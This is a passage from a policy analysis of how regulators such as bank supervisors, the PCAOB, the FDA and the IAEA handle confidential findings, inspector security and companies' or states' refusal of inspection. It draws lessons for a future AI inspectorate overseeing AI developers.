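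The secrecy goes further than the risk of a bank run can explain. Courts have protected the records of banks that no longer exist, where only the argument about candour still applies. The government has used the same argument to keep a report on HSBC secret for years. The bank escaped prosecution over money laundering in 2012 by accepting an independent monitor, and Jason Leopold, then a BuzzFeed reporter, asked for the monitor's report. The Department of Justice's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2024) records that an appeals court threw out a ruling for the government in 2024 and sent the case back. Berg (2026), in *BuzzFeed Loses Bid To Unseal HSBC Laundering Report*, reports that the trial judge then let the government withhold the whole document, because releasing even a redacted copy could make foreign regulators less willing to cooperate. That ruling is under appeal, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's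 *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) shows that a coalition of business groups supports secrecy.

The strongest criticism is that secrecy also protects the supervisors. Peter Conti-Brown argued in *The curse of confidential supervisory information* (Brookings, 2019) that the public has almost no way to hold banks or supervisors to account. Customers do not hear about abusive practices that examiners have found, and investors may buy shares in a bank without knowing of its problems. Officials had refused to give historians some records more than a century old, and had destroyed others.

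Conti-Brown lists several remedies, the most drastic of which is to abolish the secrecy. Regulators could instead publish redacted reports or final ratings, or release everything after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its discussions of interest rates after five years. A delay seems the best of these, since an old report is unlikely to start a bank run and can still show whether the examiners did their job. It would protect candour less well, because a banker might still hesitate to speak freely if the transcript came out during their career.

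In *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, Gannon, Steele and Tahyar attack the legal basis for keeping bank examination reports secret. They are two bank lawyers and a former Treasury official who say they usually disagree about policy. The bank agencies have long claimed that the reports are government property, and since 1974 the OCC's rules have warned that anyone who discloses one without permission may face prosecution for theft. But in *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that federal fraud laws protect the government as a property owner, not as a regulator. Prosecutors then gave up a case against an employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) who had copied banks' confidential plans for their own failure. The trial judge in that case had already found that the agency lost nothing of value except the thumb drives.

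### The 2026 proposals

The bank agencies are moving to loosen the rules. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed letting the banks it supervises share confidential findings more widely without asking first, and the OCC made a similar proposal on 3 August. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) sets out the terms. The OCC would let a bank share findings with its affiliates, US-based service providers, a candidate for a senior job, up to two possible merger partners and their US advisers, and trade associations that collect anonymous data. Most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The OCC would also drop its warning of criminal penalties, following a presidential order against criminalizing regulatory breaches.

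The OCC's proposal would also change what counts as confidential. At present it is often unclear whether a bank's own business plan becomes confidential once an examiner has a copy. Under the proposal, only the copy in the agency's files would be confidential. Simpson Thacher doubts that this settles harder cases, such as an internal memo in which bank staff discuss what the examiners told them.

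These changes would mostly help banks do business. They would do little to answer the criticism that outsiders cannot check the supervisors' work. Both agencies would allow the release of findings, but only after 25 years, when most of the examiners and bankers involved would have retired. US Senator Hagerty, who wrote to the agencies in June to urge reform, also called confidentiality a useful part of supervision (Hagerty, 2026), which suggests that even politicians pressing for change do not want to make the files public.

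### When enforcement orders became public

Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, provide some evidence on how publication affects banks and supervisors. They studied the 1989 law that made US bank regulators publish their enforcement orders, comparing orders issued from 1989 to 1997 with earlier ones. They identified the earlier orders from published termination notices and from 1983 and 1984 records in the National Archives.

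Chicago Booth reports that bank regulators acted more often and sooner after a law made their orders public. Before the law, a bank with many bad loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one with few (at the 25th). Afterwards it was 1.75 times as likely. The effect was stronger in counties where more newspapers circulated. Regulators there were 40 per cent more likely to issue an order than before the law, and they acted 31 per cent faster. The law also changed much else about banking, but the effects of nationwide changes should not have depended on local newspapers, so the difference between counties suggests that publicity mattered.

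The orders became harder to read. They grew 46 per cent longer, used more standard phrases, and required about five and a half more years of education to understand. Regulators seem to have written more defensively once outsiders were reading them.

Banks that received an order were 36 to 45 per cent more likely to fail after the law than before it, and failed almost nine months earlier. Depositors withdrew money when they read the news, which supports the argument about runs. These figures may be too high, because banks that failed while under an order may never have received a termination notice, and so could be missing from the pre-law group. *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, a second paper by Kleymenova and Tomy, found that the money mostly went to neighbouring banks and came back in the years after the order ended. The damage did not spread from the troubled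 bank to the rest of the banking system.

An AI developer has no depositors, so the argument about bank runs hardly applies, but publishing an unrepaired security weakness could help someone steal a model. The argument about candour does apply, because an engineer might not tell an inspector about a worrying test result if it would be published the next day. An AI regulator could reasonably delay publication, but it would have a weak case for the permanent secrecy that banks have.

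### Twelve months to fix the problem

The PCAOB publishes some of its findings straight away and uses the threat of publishing the rest to press firms to fix problems. Each report on an accounting firm has a public part, which describes audits that inspectors found deficient without naming the clients. Another part contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, meaning its general arrangements for ensuring sound audits, such as training and supervision. Under section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB may not publish these criticisms if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the board publishes them if the firm fails to do so.

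The firm has a reason to fix the fault, and less reason to fight over the wording of a criticism that may never be published. The threat of publication works only if the board sometimes carries it out. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte, the first time it had done so for one of the four largest firms. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explained that the board publishes such criticisms when a firm has not made enough progress. But the inspection report dated from May 2008, so clients and investors waited almost three and a half years to read them. The 12 months cover only the firm's work on the problem, and the board then takes more time to judge the result.

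The accounting researcher Albert Nagy found in 2014 that audit firms lost market share after the board published criticisms they had not fixed. This gives other firms a reason to fix criticisms before the board publishes them, though the finding does not show that audits improved.

Nobody outside the board can tell whether it accepts poor repairs, because it never publishes the criticisms it considers fixed. Readers also can't tell from the public part of the reports why deficient audits at the four largest firms dropped sharply between 2024 and 2025. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article calculated a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck alone explains the drop, but the cause could be better auditing or a change in how inspectors choose or judge audits.

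An AI regulator could copy the 12-month delay and set a deadline for its own decision. It could also publish the criticisms a firm has addressed after a few years, when publication would no longer do the firm much harm. Some problems need a shorter deadline, since a developer may release several new models in 12 months.

### From the New York Fed to Goldman Sachs

In July 2014 Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, passed him confidential documents. Bansal shared some of them at Goldman, where his work included advising a bank he had once examined. That autumn Goldman reported the matter to the authorities and dismissed him.

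New York State's financial regulator fined Goldman $50 million in 2015, and the Federal Reserve fined it another $36.3 million in 2016. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to stealing government property and received probation, community service and small fines.

The prosecution relied on the government-property theory that *Kelly* later weakened, so prosecutors would now need another charge. The Trade Secrets Act may not cover staff of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, which are separate corporations, not ordinary federal agencies. Another law makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans, but it does not cover examination ratings. A law that creates an AI inspectorate should state exactly which people and information its duty of confidentiality covers.

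The rules on later employment also failed. For one year after leaving, a senior US bank examiner may not take a job at a bank he or she recently examined. This did not stop Bansal from joining a different firm and working there on the business of a bank he had recently examined.

### Inspectors who gathered intelligence

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, a harder task than domestic regulators face. Iraq hid much of its programme, and UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own, so it borrowed staff, equipment and information from governments, above all the United States.

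By the mid-1990s inspectors were intercepting the radio messages of Iraqi security units to learn how officials moved evidence before a visit. They had good reason to, but the same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were also useful to any government that wanted to remove him. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections for its own purposes. According to the Washington Post, American agents had hidden equipment in the commission's monitoring system to listen to Iraqi military communications and had not told the commission's leaders.

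UNSCOM's staff had already withdrawn from Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let them back. Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years, often as an excuse for obstruction, and the reports made the accusation much easier to believe. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a new body whose staff worked for the UN rather than their home governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in exchange.

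This case is relevant to AI inspections because many of the people who understand the largest training runs work for companies or governments in the United States and China, the two leading countries. A treaty body would have to borrow some of them, and an inspector on loan who saw a rival's training methods could bring that knowledge home. If the body followed Blix's rule of accepting tips and sending nothing back, it could use what governments know without becoming a source for them.

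### Inspectors as targets

A company's secrets may be easier to steal from its regulator than from the company itself. In February 2025 the OCC, a US bank regulator, discovered that hackers had been reading its staff's emails, some of which contained sensitive information on banks' financial health. The hackers had accessed more than 150,000 emails since June 2023, according to Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack*. Banks also regularly send the OCC reports on weaknesses in their own computer security.

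Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending information electronically to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) after a breach at the agency. Some banks had learned how serious the breach was only from the press, in April. The OCC's on-site examiners kept their access, so supervision continued, but David Weber, a former enforcement lawyer at the agency, called the banks' move a breakdown of its power to examine. The regulator's poor security had given the banks a defensible reason to withhold information.

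AI evaluators are now in a similar position. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, works for competing developers at once. For a single risk report this year, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Someone who stole all of its files could learn about unreleased work at all four companies.

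METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only one project team may see. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, staff refer to the model by a code name such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation. Only researchers working on that model can see its answers. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because refusing to answer can reveal information. For example, if METR says it has no access to one model, declining to comment on another suggests that it does have access to that one. Its list of easy mistakes includes calendar entries, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms.

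In August 2026, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material set up a personal server and accidentally left it without a working login. An attacker found it, stole a key to publicly available models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. A developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill alerted staff, who were also used to heavy traffic from their own tests.

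The attack in May came closer to reaching confidential data. Hackers who appeared to want money, and perhaps access to unreleased models, spent weeks probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. At the same time, a flaw in a public page let a skilled visitor read unpublished test results. Someone had mistakenly put results from private models in the page's database, which was meant to hold nothing sensitive. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR concluded that the hackers had tried the page in passing but had not found the flaw.

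No sensitive information got out in either incident, as far as METR and its security consultants could tell. The May attack is still worrying because the sorting of secrets had failed and an outsider noticed first. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It described its mistakes in more detail than most public bodies would have, although it showed the account to some of the developers it works with before publishing.

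### Ways to hold fewer secrets

Inspectors can avoid some of this risk by reading sensitive material on the company's premises. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement allows this for especially sensitive design information, which the state can keep as long as the agency can return to examine it. American bank regulators adopted a similar policy in July 2026. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets a bank identify documents it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams or detailed results of security tests. Examiners may read these on site or on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted version. The agencies also promise to tell banks about a serious confirmed or suspected breach within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it happened and identifying which banks it affects.

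Industry groups would go further. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, from the securities trade association SIFMA, recommends that firms keep control of access by hosting the documents or sharing a screen. ICBA, which represents small banks, adds that firms could supply summaries in place of raw data. Summaries are a bad idea for anything an examiner needs to check, because the firm chooses what goes into them. The July policy has a better rule, since examiners can still insist on the original.

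Reading on site keeps sensitive records off the inspector's own systems, but the company can watch which files the inspector opens and guess what the inspector suspects. METR examined an incident at OpenAI on site for six days in August 2026, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The redaction terms such evaluators have agreed with the company determine what they may publish afterwards.

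An inspector who keeps no copies may be unable to prove a violation a year later if the company disputes what a file contained. One solution is for the inspector to keep a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody can work out the contents of a large file from its hash. The company stores the original, and a court can later check that it matches the hash. The company could still hide or destroy the file and claim to have lost it, so the law should treat a missing original as evidence against the company.

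Dividing staff into compartments limits the damage from any one leak and makes each secret less likely to get out. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. If 50 people know it, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 39 per cent, but with five people it is about 5 per cent. The drawback is that nobody sees all the evidence. The Davis-Besse inspectors missed the hole in the reactor because no one put the separate warning signs together, and strict compartments would make that mistake more likely. A small senior group with access to every compartment could reduce the risk, though its members would then be the most attractive targets.

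Only limits on later employment can protect what staff remember. The American rule for bank examiners covers the bank they examined, but an official who has spent a year inside one AI developer would be even more valuable to its closest rival. An AI regulator's rule should therefore cover every developer it supervises, and probably their main suppliers. That would make it harder to recruit engineers who could earn several times as much in industry, so the government would have to pay inspectors during the waiting period after they leave. A year's salary for one inspector would be much less than the fines Goldman paid.

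## Responding to delay, denial and refusal

A company may refuse an inspection because it doesn't trust the inspector to keep its secrets, or because it has broken the law and knows what the inspector would find. A regulator cannot tell from outside which reason applies, so it has to set penalties for refusal that would deter a company that has broken the law.

### What refusal has to cost

Suppose a company is hiding a violation that inspectors would be sure to find, and being caught would cost it $100 million. If the fine for refusing entry is $5 million, the company saves $95 million by refusing, so the fine works as a fee for avoiding inspection. An innocent company will usually let inspectors in, because refusing would cost it $5 million and gain it only some privacy.

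To remove a company's reason to refuse entry, the penalty for refusal should be at least as large as the penalty for the worst violation inspectors could find. A smaller penalty is sometimes enough, because inspectors miss things. If a violation carries a $100 million penalty and inspectors would find it only half the time, a $50 million penalty for refusal would be enough. But the company knows how well it has hidden the evidence and the regulator does not, so the safe penalty is the full $100 million.

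Obstruction that inspectors may not notice needs a larger penalty than obstruction they are sure to notice. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by shredding records before it lets inspectors in, and inspectors catch one shredder in four. The penalty would have to be at least $400 million, since the company expects to pay it only a quarter of the time. Few legislatures would agree to that. It is usually easier to make shredding harder to hide. If inspectors caught three shredders in four, a penalty of about $133 million would be enough.

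Heavy penalties can also frighten an innocent company into dropping a legitimate objection, such as an objection to handing over its lawyers' advice. Letting a judge hear the objection before the penalty starts, as in the hotel register case, avoids this.

### Refusal that makes a drug illegal

Refusing an FDA inspector was an offence before 2012. But the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act itself set a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $1,000 fine for a first offence, and American prosecutors could rarely reach the managers of a plant in India or China. In July 2012 Congress penalised the product instead, by classing a drug as adulterated if the plant's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection or refuses to permit one. "Adulterated" otherwise covers contaminated or badly made drugs.

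If a company delays, denies or refuses an FDA inspection, the law treats its drugs as adulterated and bans their sale across state lines, even if the FDA has not shown that anything is wrong with them. AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* calls this a powerful bargaining tool, because a company must either give access or lose the right to market its product. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

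Congress also told the FDA to explain what the law's wording covers. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) gives examples of conduct that counts and explanations the agency may accept for it.

| Conduct | Examples | Explanations the FDA may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Asking for a later date without a good reason; leaving the investigator in a conference room without documents | The records are off site or need translating |
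| Denial | Sending staff home and telling the investigator that the plant is not producing anything | The plant is closed for scheduled maintenance when an unannounced investigator arrives |
| Limiting | Stopping production so that nobody can watch it; blocking photographs; deleting columns from a spreadsheet | The investigator must put on sterile clothing first; photography would damage the product |
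| Refusal | Leaving a door locked; ignoring the investigator's calls while staff are clearly at work | The FDA lists none, but says it will consider any reasonable explanation |

The FDA's examples of limiting an inspection matter most for AI, because a developer could hand over a log of its training runs that looks complete but is missing a column. The FDA also considers it limiting to lock a spreadsheet so that investigators cannot search or sort it.

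The guidance does not bind companies or courts, and some of it goes further than the text of the statute. Section 704, which gives the FDA its power to inspect, mentions neither photographs nor interviews with staff. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Inspections* reports that much of the argument has been about photographs, and that a warning letter to Brands International Corporation in December 2024 raised the question of interviews. A new law should list both as inspection powers, so that inspectors don't have to argue about them on site.

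The FDA enforces all this against foreign plants through import alerts. Under an alert, border staff may detain a company's products without examining them. The agency can refuse an import that merely appears adulterated, so it doesn't have to prove its case in court first. The company has to persuade the agency to lift the alert. For a plant in the United States, the FDA normally has to ask a court to seize the drugs or order the plant to stop.

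For a foreign company, this comes close to what the refusal rule requires. A disastrous inspection and a refusal would both probably lead to an import alert. Refusal may well be worse, because it affects every drug from the plant, while an inspection might have found a problem with only one. The rule works less well for an individual manager. An American executive whose files would prove fraud could go to prison if an investigator read them, and might prefer to lose the plant's sales, especially when shareholders bear most of that loss.

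### Torn records at Intas

Companies that are afraid to refuse an inspection can still destroy evidence. Three FDA investigators inspected an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in western India from 22 November to 2 December 2022 and wrote a 36-page list of observations (FDA, 2022). On the first day, they noticed staff from the quality control laboratory and the production and engineering departments tearing up original records, according to Fierce Pharma's *Burn after reading*.

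In a warning letter the following July, FDA (2023) described plastic bags of torn documents under a stairwell, in a scrap room and on a truck outside. An analyst had poured acetic acid into a bin containing slips from a laboratory balance. Each slip records what an analyst weighed and when. Without the slips, an investigator who sees a passing test result can't tell whether the analyst got it on the first attempt or kept weighing new samples until one passed.

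The investigators could prove that staff had destroyed records, but not what most of those records contained. If the regulator punishes only the faults it can prove, a company with bad enough records gains by destroying them. The regulator can remove this incentive by treating a missing record as the worst plausible result, in addition to punishing the destruction. This approach suits drug regulation fairly well, because a manufacturer has to be able to show that each batch passed its tests.

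In 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron, the US Congress made it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal agency, with a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. That threat is much more remote for a laboratory analyst in India than for someone in the United States.

According to the trade blog Qvents, the FDA put the Intas plant on an import alert in June 2023, about six months after the inspection. It had to weigh that step against a shortage of cancer drugs that followed when Intas stopped production. In March 2026 the agency sent Intas another warning letter for violations that included failing to investigate unexplained discrepancies thoroughly (FDA, 2026).

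### China and the audit files

Sometimes a firm's own government forbids it to open its files to inspectors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires any accounting firm that audits a company listed in the United States to register with the PCAOB and accept inspection, wherever the firm is. China would not allow these inspections. Its officials argued that audit files might contain state secrets and that foreign inspectors had no authority on Chinese territory. An auditor in Shanghai therefore could not comply with American law without breaking Chinese law.

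Punishing the auditors did not get PCAOB inspectors access to the files of most Chinese companies listed in New York. In a related dispute over files for fraud investigations, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took the Chinese arms of the four largest accounting firms to an administrative judge, who ordered a six-month suspension in 2014. The firms appealed, and settled the next year for $500,000 each.

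In 2020 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, which was listed on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had invented some $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which penalizes the audited companies when their auditors cannot be fully inspected. The PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting completely. If so, the SEC identifies the companies that use auditors there. Under the original Act, a company's shares could no longer be traded in the United States once it had been identified three years in a row (Linklaters, *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*, 2022). Congress cut the period to two years at the end of 2022.

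In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect firms based in mainland China or Hong Kong because of positions the Chinese authorities had taken (PCAOB, 2021). By December 2022 the SEC had named 172 companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to Quartz's *The US accounting watchdog’s milestone ends uncertainty over Chinese firms’ stock market* (2022), which also reports that 262 Chinese companies, worth $775 billion, were on US exchanges that September. Trading bans could have begun by early 2024.

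The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022, and the PCAOB then tested it. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong at the offices of the accounting firms KPMG and PwC. They chose which audits to examine, read complete, unredacted files, and took testimony. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding against China.

The inspections were worth the trouble. In reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined, which suggests that the inspectors saw real files. The results do not show that Chinese auditors were unusually bad, because weak results are common in first inspections, as the PCAOB had noted the previous December.

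The board's chair, Erica Williams, said the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. That seems right, given that *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) puts the wait for full compliance at more than 15 years. Several features of the law made the threat believable:

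- The ban fell on large companies that had influence in Beijing, and the auditors had much less.
- It followed automatically from the PCAOB's finding, so American officials could not easily trade it away in other negotiations.
- The United States controls its own stock exchanges and needed nobody's agreement to close them.

Admitting the inspectors also posed less risk to China than it might seem, because they wanted to check audits and had no general right to examine Chinese companies. The most sensitive files may have been leaving the inspectors' reach anyway, since five of the largest state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced in August 2022 that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. The Chinese government seems to have valued secrecy more than access to American investors, though the companies gave other reasons, such as low trading volumes.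 If a regulator's only sanction is to bar companies from a market, it cannot use that threat to compel a company that is willing to leave.

The companies can stay listed only if China continues to give inspectors access. The PCAOB can reconsider its decision at any point if the authorities obstruct it (PCAOB, *FACT SHEET*, 2022). It does not appear to have made a new finding against China since then. In November 2026 it set up an enforcement unit for international cases (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

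The countries that make advanced AI chips could stop selling to a buyer that refused checks, much as a stock exchange can delist a company that refuses an audit.

### North Korea and Syria

If a state refuses inspection, the IAEA's board of 35 governments can declare it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto any penalty. The IAEA does not control access to any market, so it cannot respond by shutting the state out of one.

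North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and so probably had more. Two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre seemed to hold waste that could show how much. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of both sites, and the board backed him after seeing American satellite photographs. North Korea replied that the sites were military. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.

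The board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the council asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods that would have revealed the reactor's history. An agreement with the United States that October froze the reactor, promised North Korea fuel oil and two new reactors, and put off the special inspections for years.

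Letting inspectors in might have proved that North Korea was hiding plutonium, while refusing them led only to a mildly worded resolution. The agreement did stop plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, but the special inspections never took place. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria that American officials later identified as a nuclear reactor. Syria cleared the ruins, put up a new building and let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found traces of processed uranium that did not match Syria's declared stock. Syria then refused to let them return or visit three other places that the agency suspected were linked to the reactor.

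The IAEA could have requested a special inspection in Syria but never did. North Korea's refusal in 1993 may have made such a request look pointless, though it would at least have forced Syria to refuse formally. In June 2011, after the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, the board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. The council took no action.

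Inspectors did not sample the three other sites until 2024, more than 16 years after the bombing. Although Syria had had all that time to remove evidence, the samples from one site contained uranium particles. President Bashar al-Assad fell later that year, in December, and in 2025 the new government let inspectors return to that site to take more samples. In its *EU Statement*, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) welcomed the renewed contacts and called for clarity about the Assad government's nuclear work as soon as possible.

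### Iran since June 2025

Iran had already reduced inspectors' access in February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and barred them from the workshops where it made centrifuge parts. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), names three undeclared sites and criticises Iran for sanitising locations and giving inaccurate explanations. The board delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council to leave time for diplomacy.

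Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and left the country by the end of the month. Iran's refusal of access began only on 2 July, when it enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

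According to the IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran proposed in August that inspectors ask case by case to visit undamaged plants. For damaged plants, Iran would send a report within a month of an agreement and then negotiate access. Iran and the IAEA signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium stocks, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

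Talks resumed early in 2026, but new American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, reports that of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, inspectors had recently been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station and had no information on the others. They could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had, what form it was in or where it was.

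Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By December 2026 the agency had not made its monthly check of this material for almost 18 months.

The IAEA has also never learned the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. It has had to rely on commercial satellite images, which in early 2026 showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to a tunnel complex there that had held highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

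### Why the referral did not bring inspectors back

The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Niger), with 8 abstentions. Britain and its allies argued in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), that the IAEA's statute had required this report since the finding of June 2025, and that more than a year of patience had produced no cooperation. That is a fair account of the result, although the wars make it hard to tell what patience alone would have achieved.

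Russia and China can veto new Security Council penalties on Iran. Their opposition was so firm that the Council had to vote before it could discuss the subject in October, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Ali Vaez, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, called the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the Council "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

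The Security Council had also already used its main penalty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto, known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them off, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* (2026).

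Russia and China say the move was illegal, partly because the United States had itself abandoned the deal in 2018. They have blocked the work of the committee that should oversee the sanctions. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the committee had not met in the year after the council restored it. In September 2026 Russia's ambassador said Moscow would not let sanctions be reimposed "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

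The snapback of UN sanctions was automatic, like the penalty in the American law on Chinese audits. But the United States could close its own exchanges without help, while UN sanctions depend on other governments to stop ships and freeze money. An AI treaty that relied on automatic penalties would have the same weakness unless the governments applying them controlled something the refusing state needed.

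Iran may also see little benefit in letting inspectors in. Israel and the United States bombed its plants while they were under IAEA inspection, so cooperation had not protected them. An inspector who located the surviving uranium would produce information that an attacker could use. The refusal rule compares the harm from refusing with the harm from admitting inspectors, and by 2026 Iran had already suffered much of the punishment that refusal might bring. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but that isn't a condemnation of the countries that did.

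Safety cannot explain all of the refusal. Iran has also kept inspectors out of plants that the June 2025 attacks did not touch. An American diplomat pointed out that inspectors have worked in Ukraine throughout a longer war. Iran also continued to admit inspectors at Bushehr, despite reporting attacks there in March and April 2026. It has little to lose from inspections at Bushehr, a power station that uses Russian fuel, because inspectors are unlikely to find anything embarrassing. It also has something to gain, because it needs IAEA equipment there before it can move used fuel to a new store.

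In November, the IAEA suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, 2026). At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). At the start of December, the inspectors were still shut out of the enrichment plants.

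An AI treaty would have to deal with the same fear. A list of a country's largest data centres, with their locations and what they are training, would help anyone planning to attack them. Governments are unlikely to hand over the list, or to keep updating it, if they expect the other side to strike anyway.

### Staff who are afraid to talk

An organisation can show inspectors every room and still keep them ignorant by making its staff afraid to speak. This kind of obstruction takes little effort and leaves little evidence, because managers don't have to give any orders if staff remember that the last engineer who complained was punished.

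The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) forbids nuclear licensees and their contractors, under 10 CFR 50.7, to punish employees for reporting possible violations, testifying or refusing to take part in illegal work. Punishment includes dismissal and changes to pay or conditions. A punished employee can complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and may win reinstatement and back pay. The NRC can separately fine the company or suspend or revoke its licence. The rule also bars companies from writing agreements, including settlements with departing staff, that would discourage anyone from going to the regulator.

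The threat to the licence matters more than the fines. In 1996, after years of complaints about retaliation at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, the NRC ordered the owner to bring in an outside body to oversee how it handled employees' safety concerns. All three reactors were shut at the time, and the owner needed the commission's approval to restart them. Most other remedies arrive late. An engineer who wins a retaliation case after two years can't recover that time, and colleagues who watched may decide to keep quiet.

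Since 2011, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 has forbidden anyone to impede a person from telling the commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had silenced, but fined KBR $130,000 because the wording could deter people from reporting.

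That approach is sensible, since a regulator will seldom hear from people who were successfully silenced. But a $130,000 penalty fails the refusal rule, because a whistleblower's report could cost a large company far more. Later penalties have been larger. In January 2024 a JPMorgan subsidiary paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from approaching the SEC.

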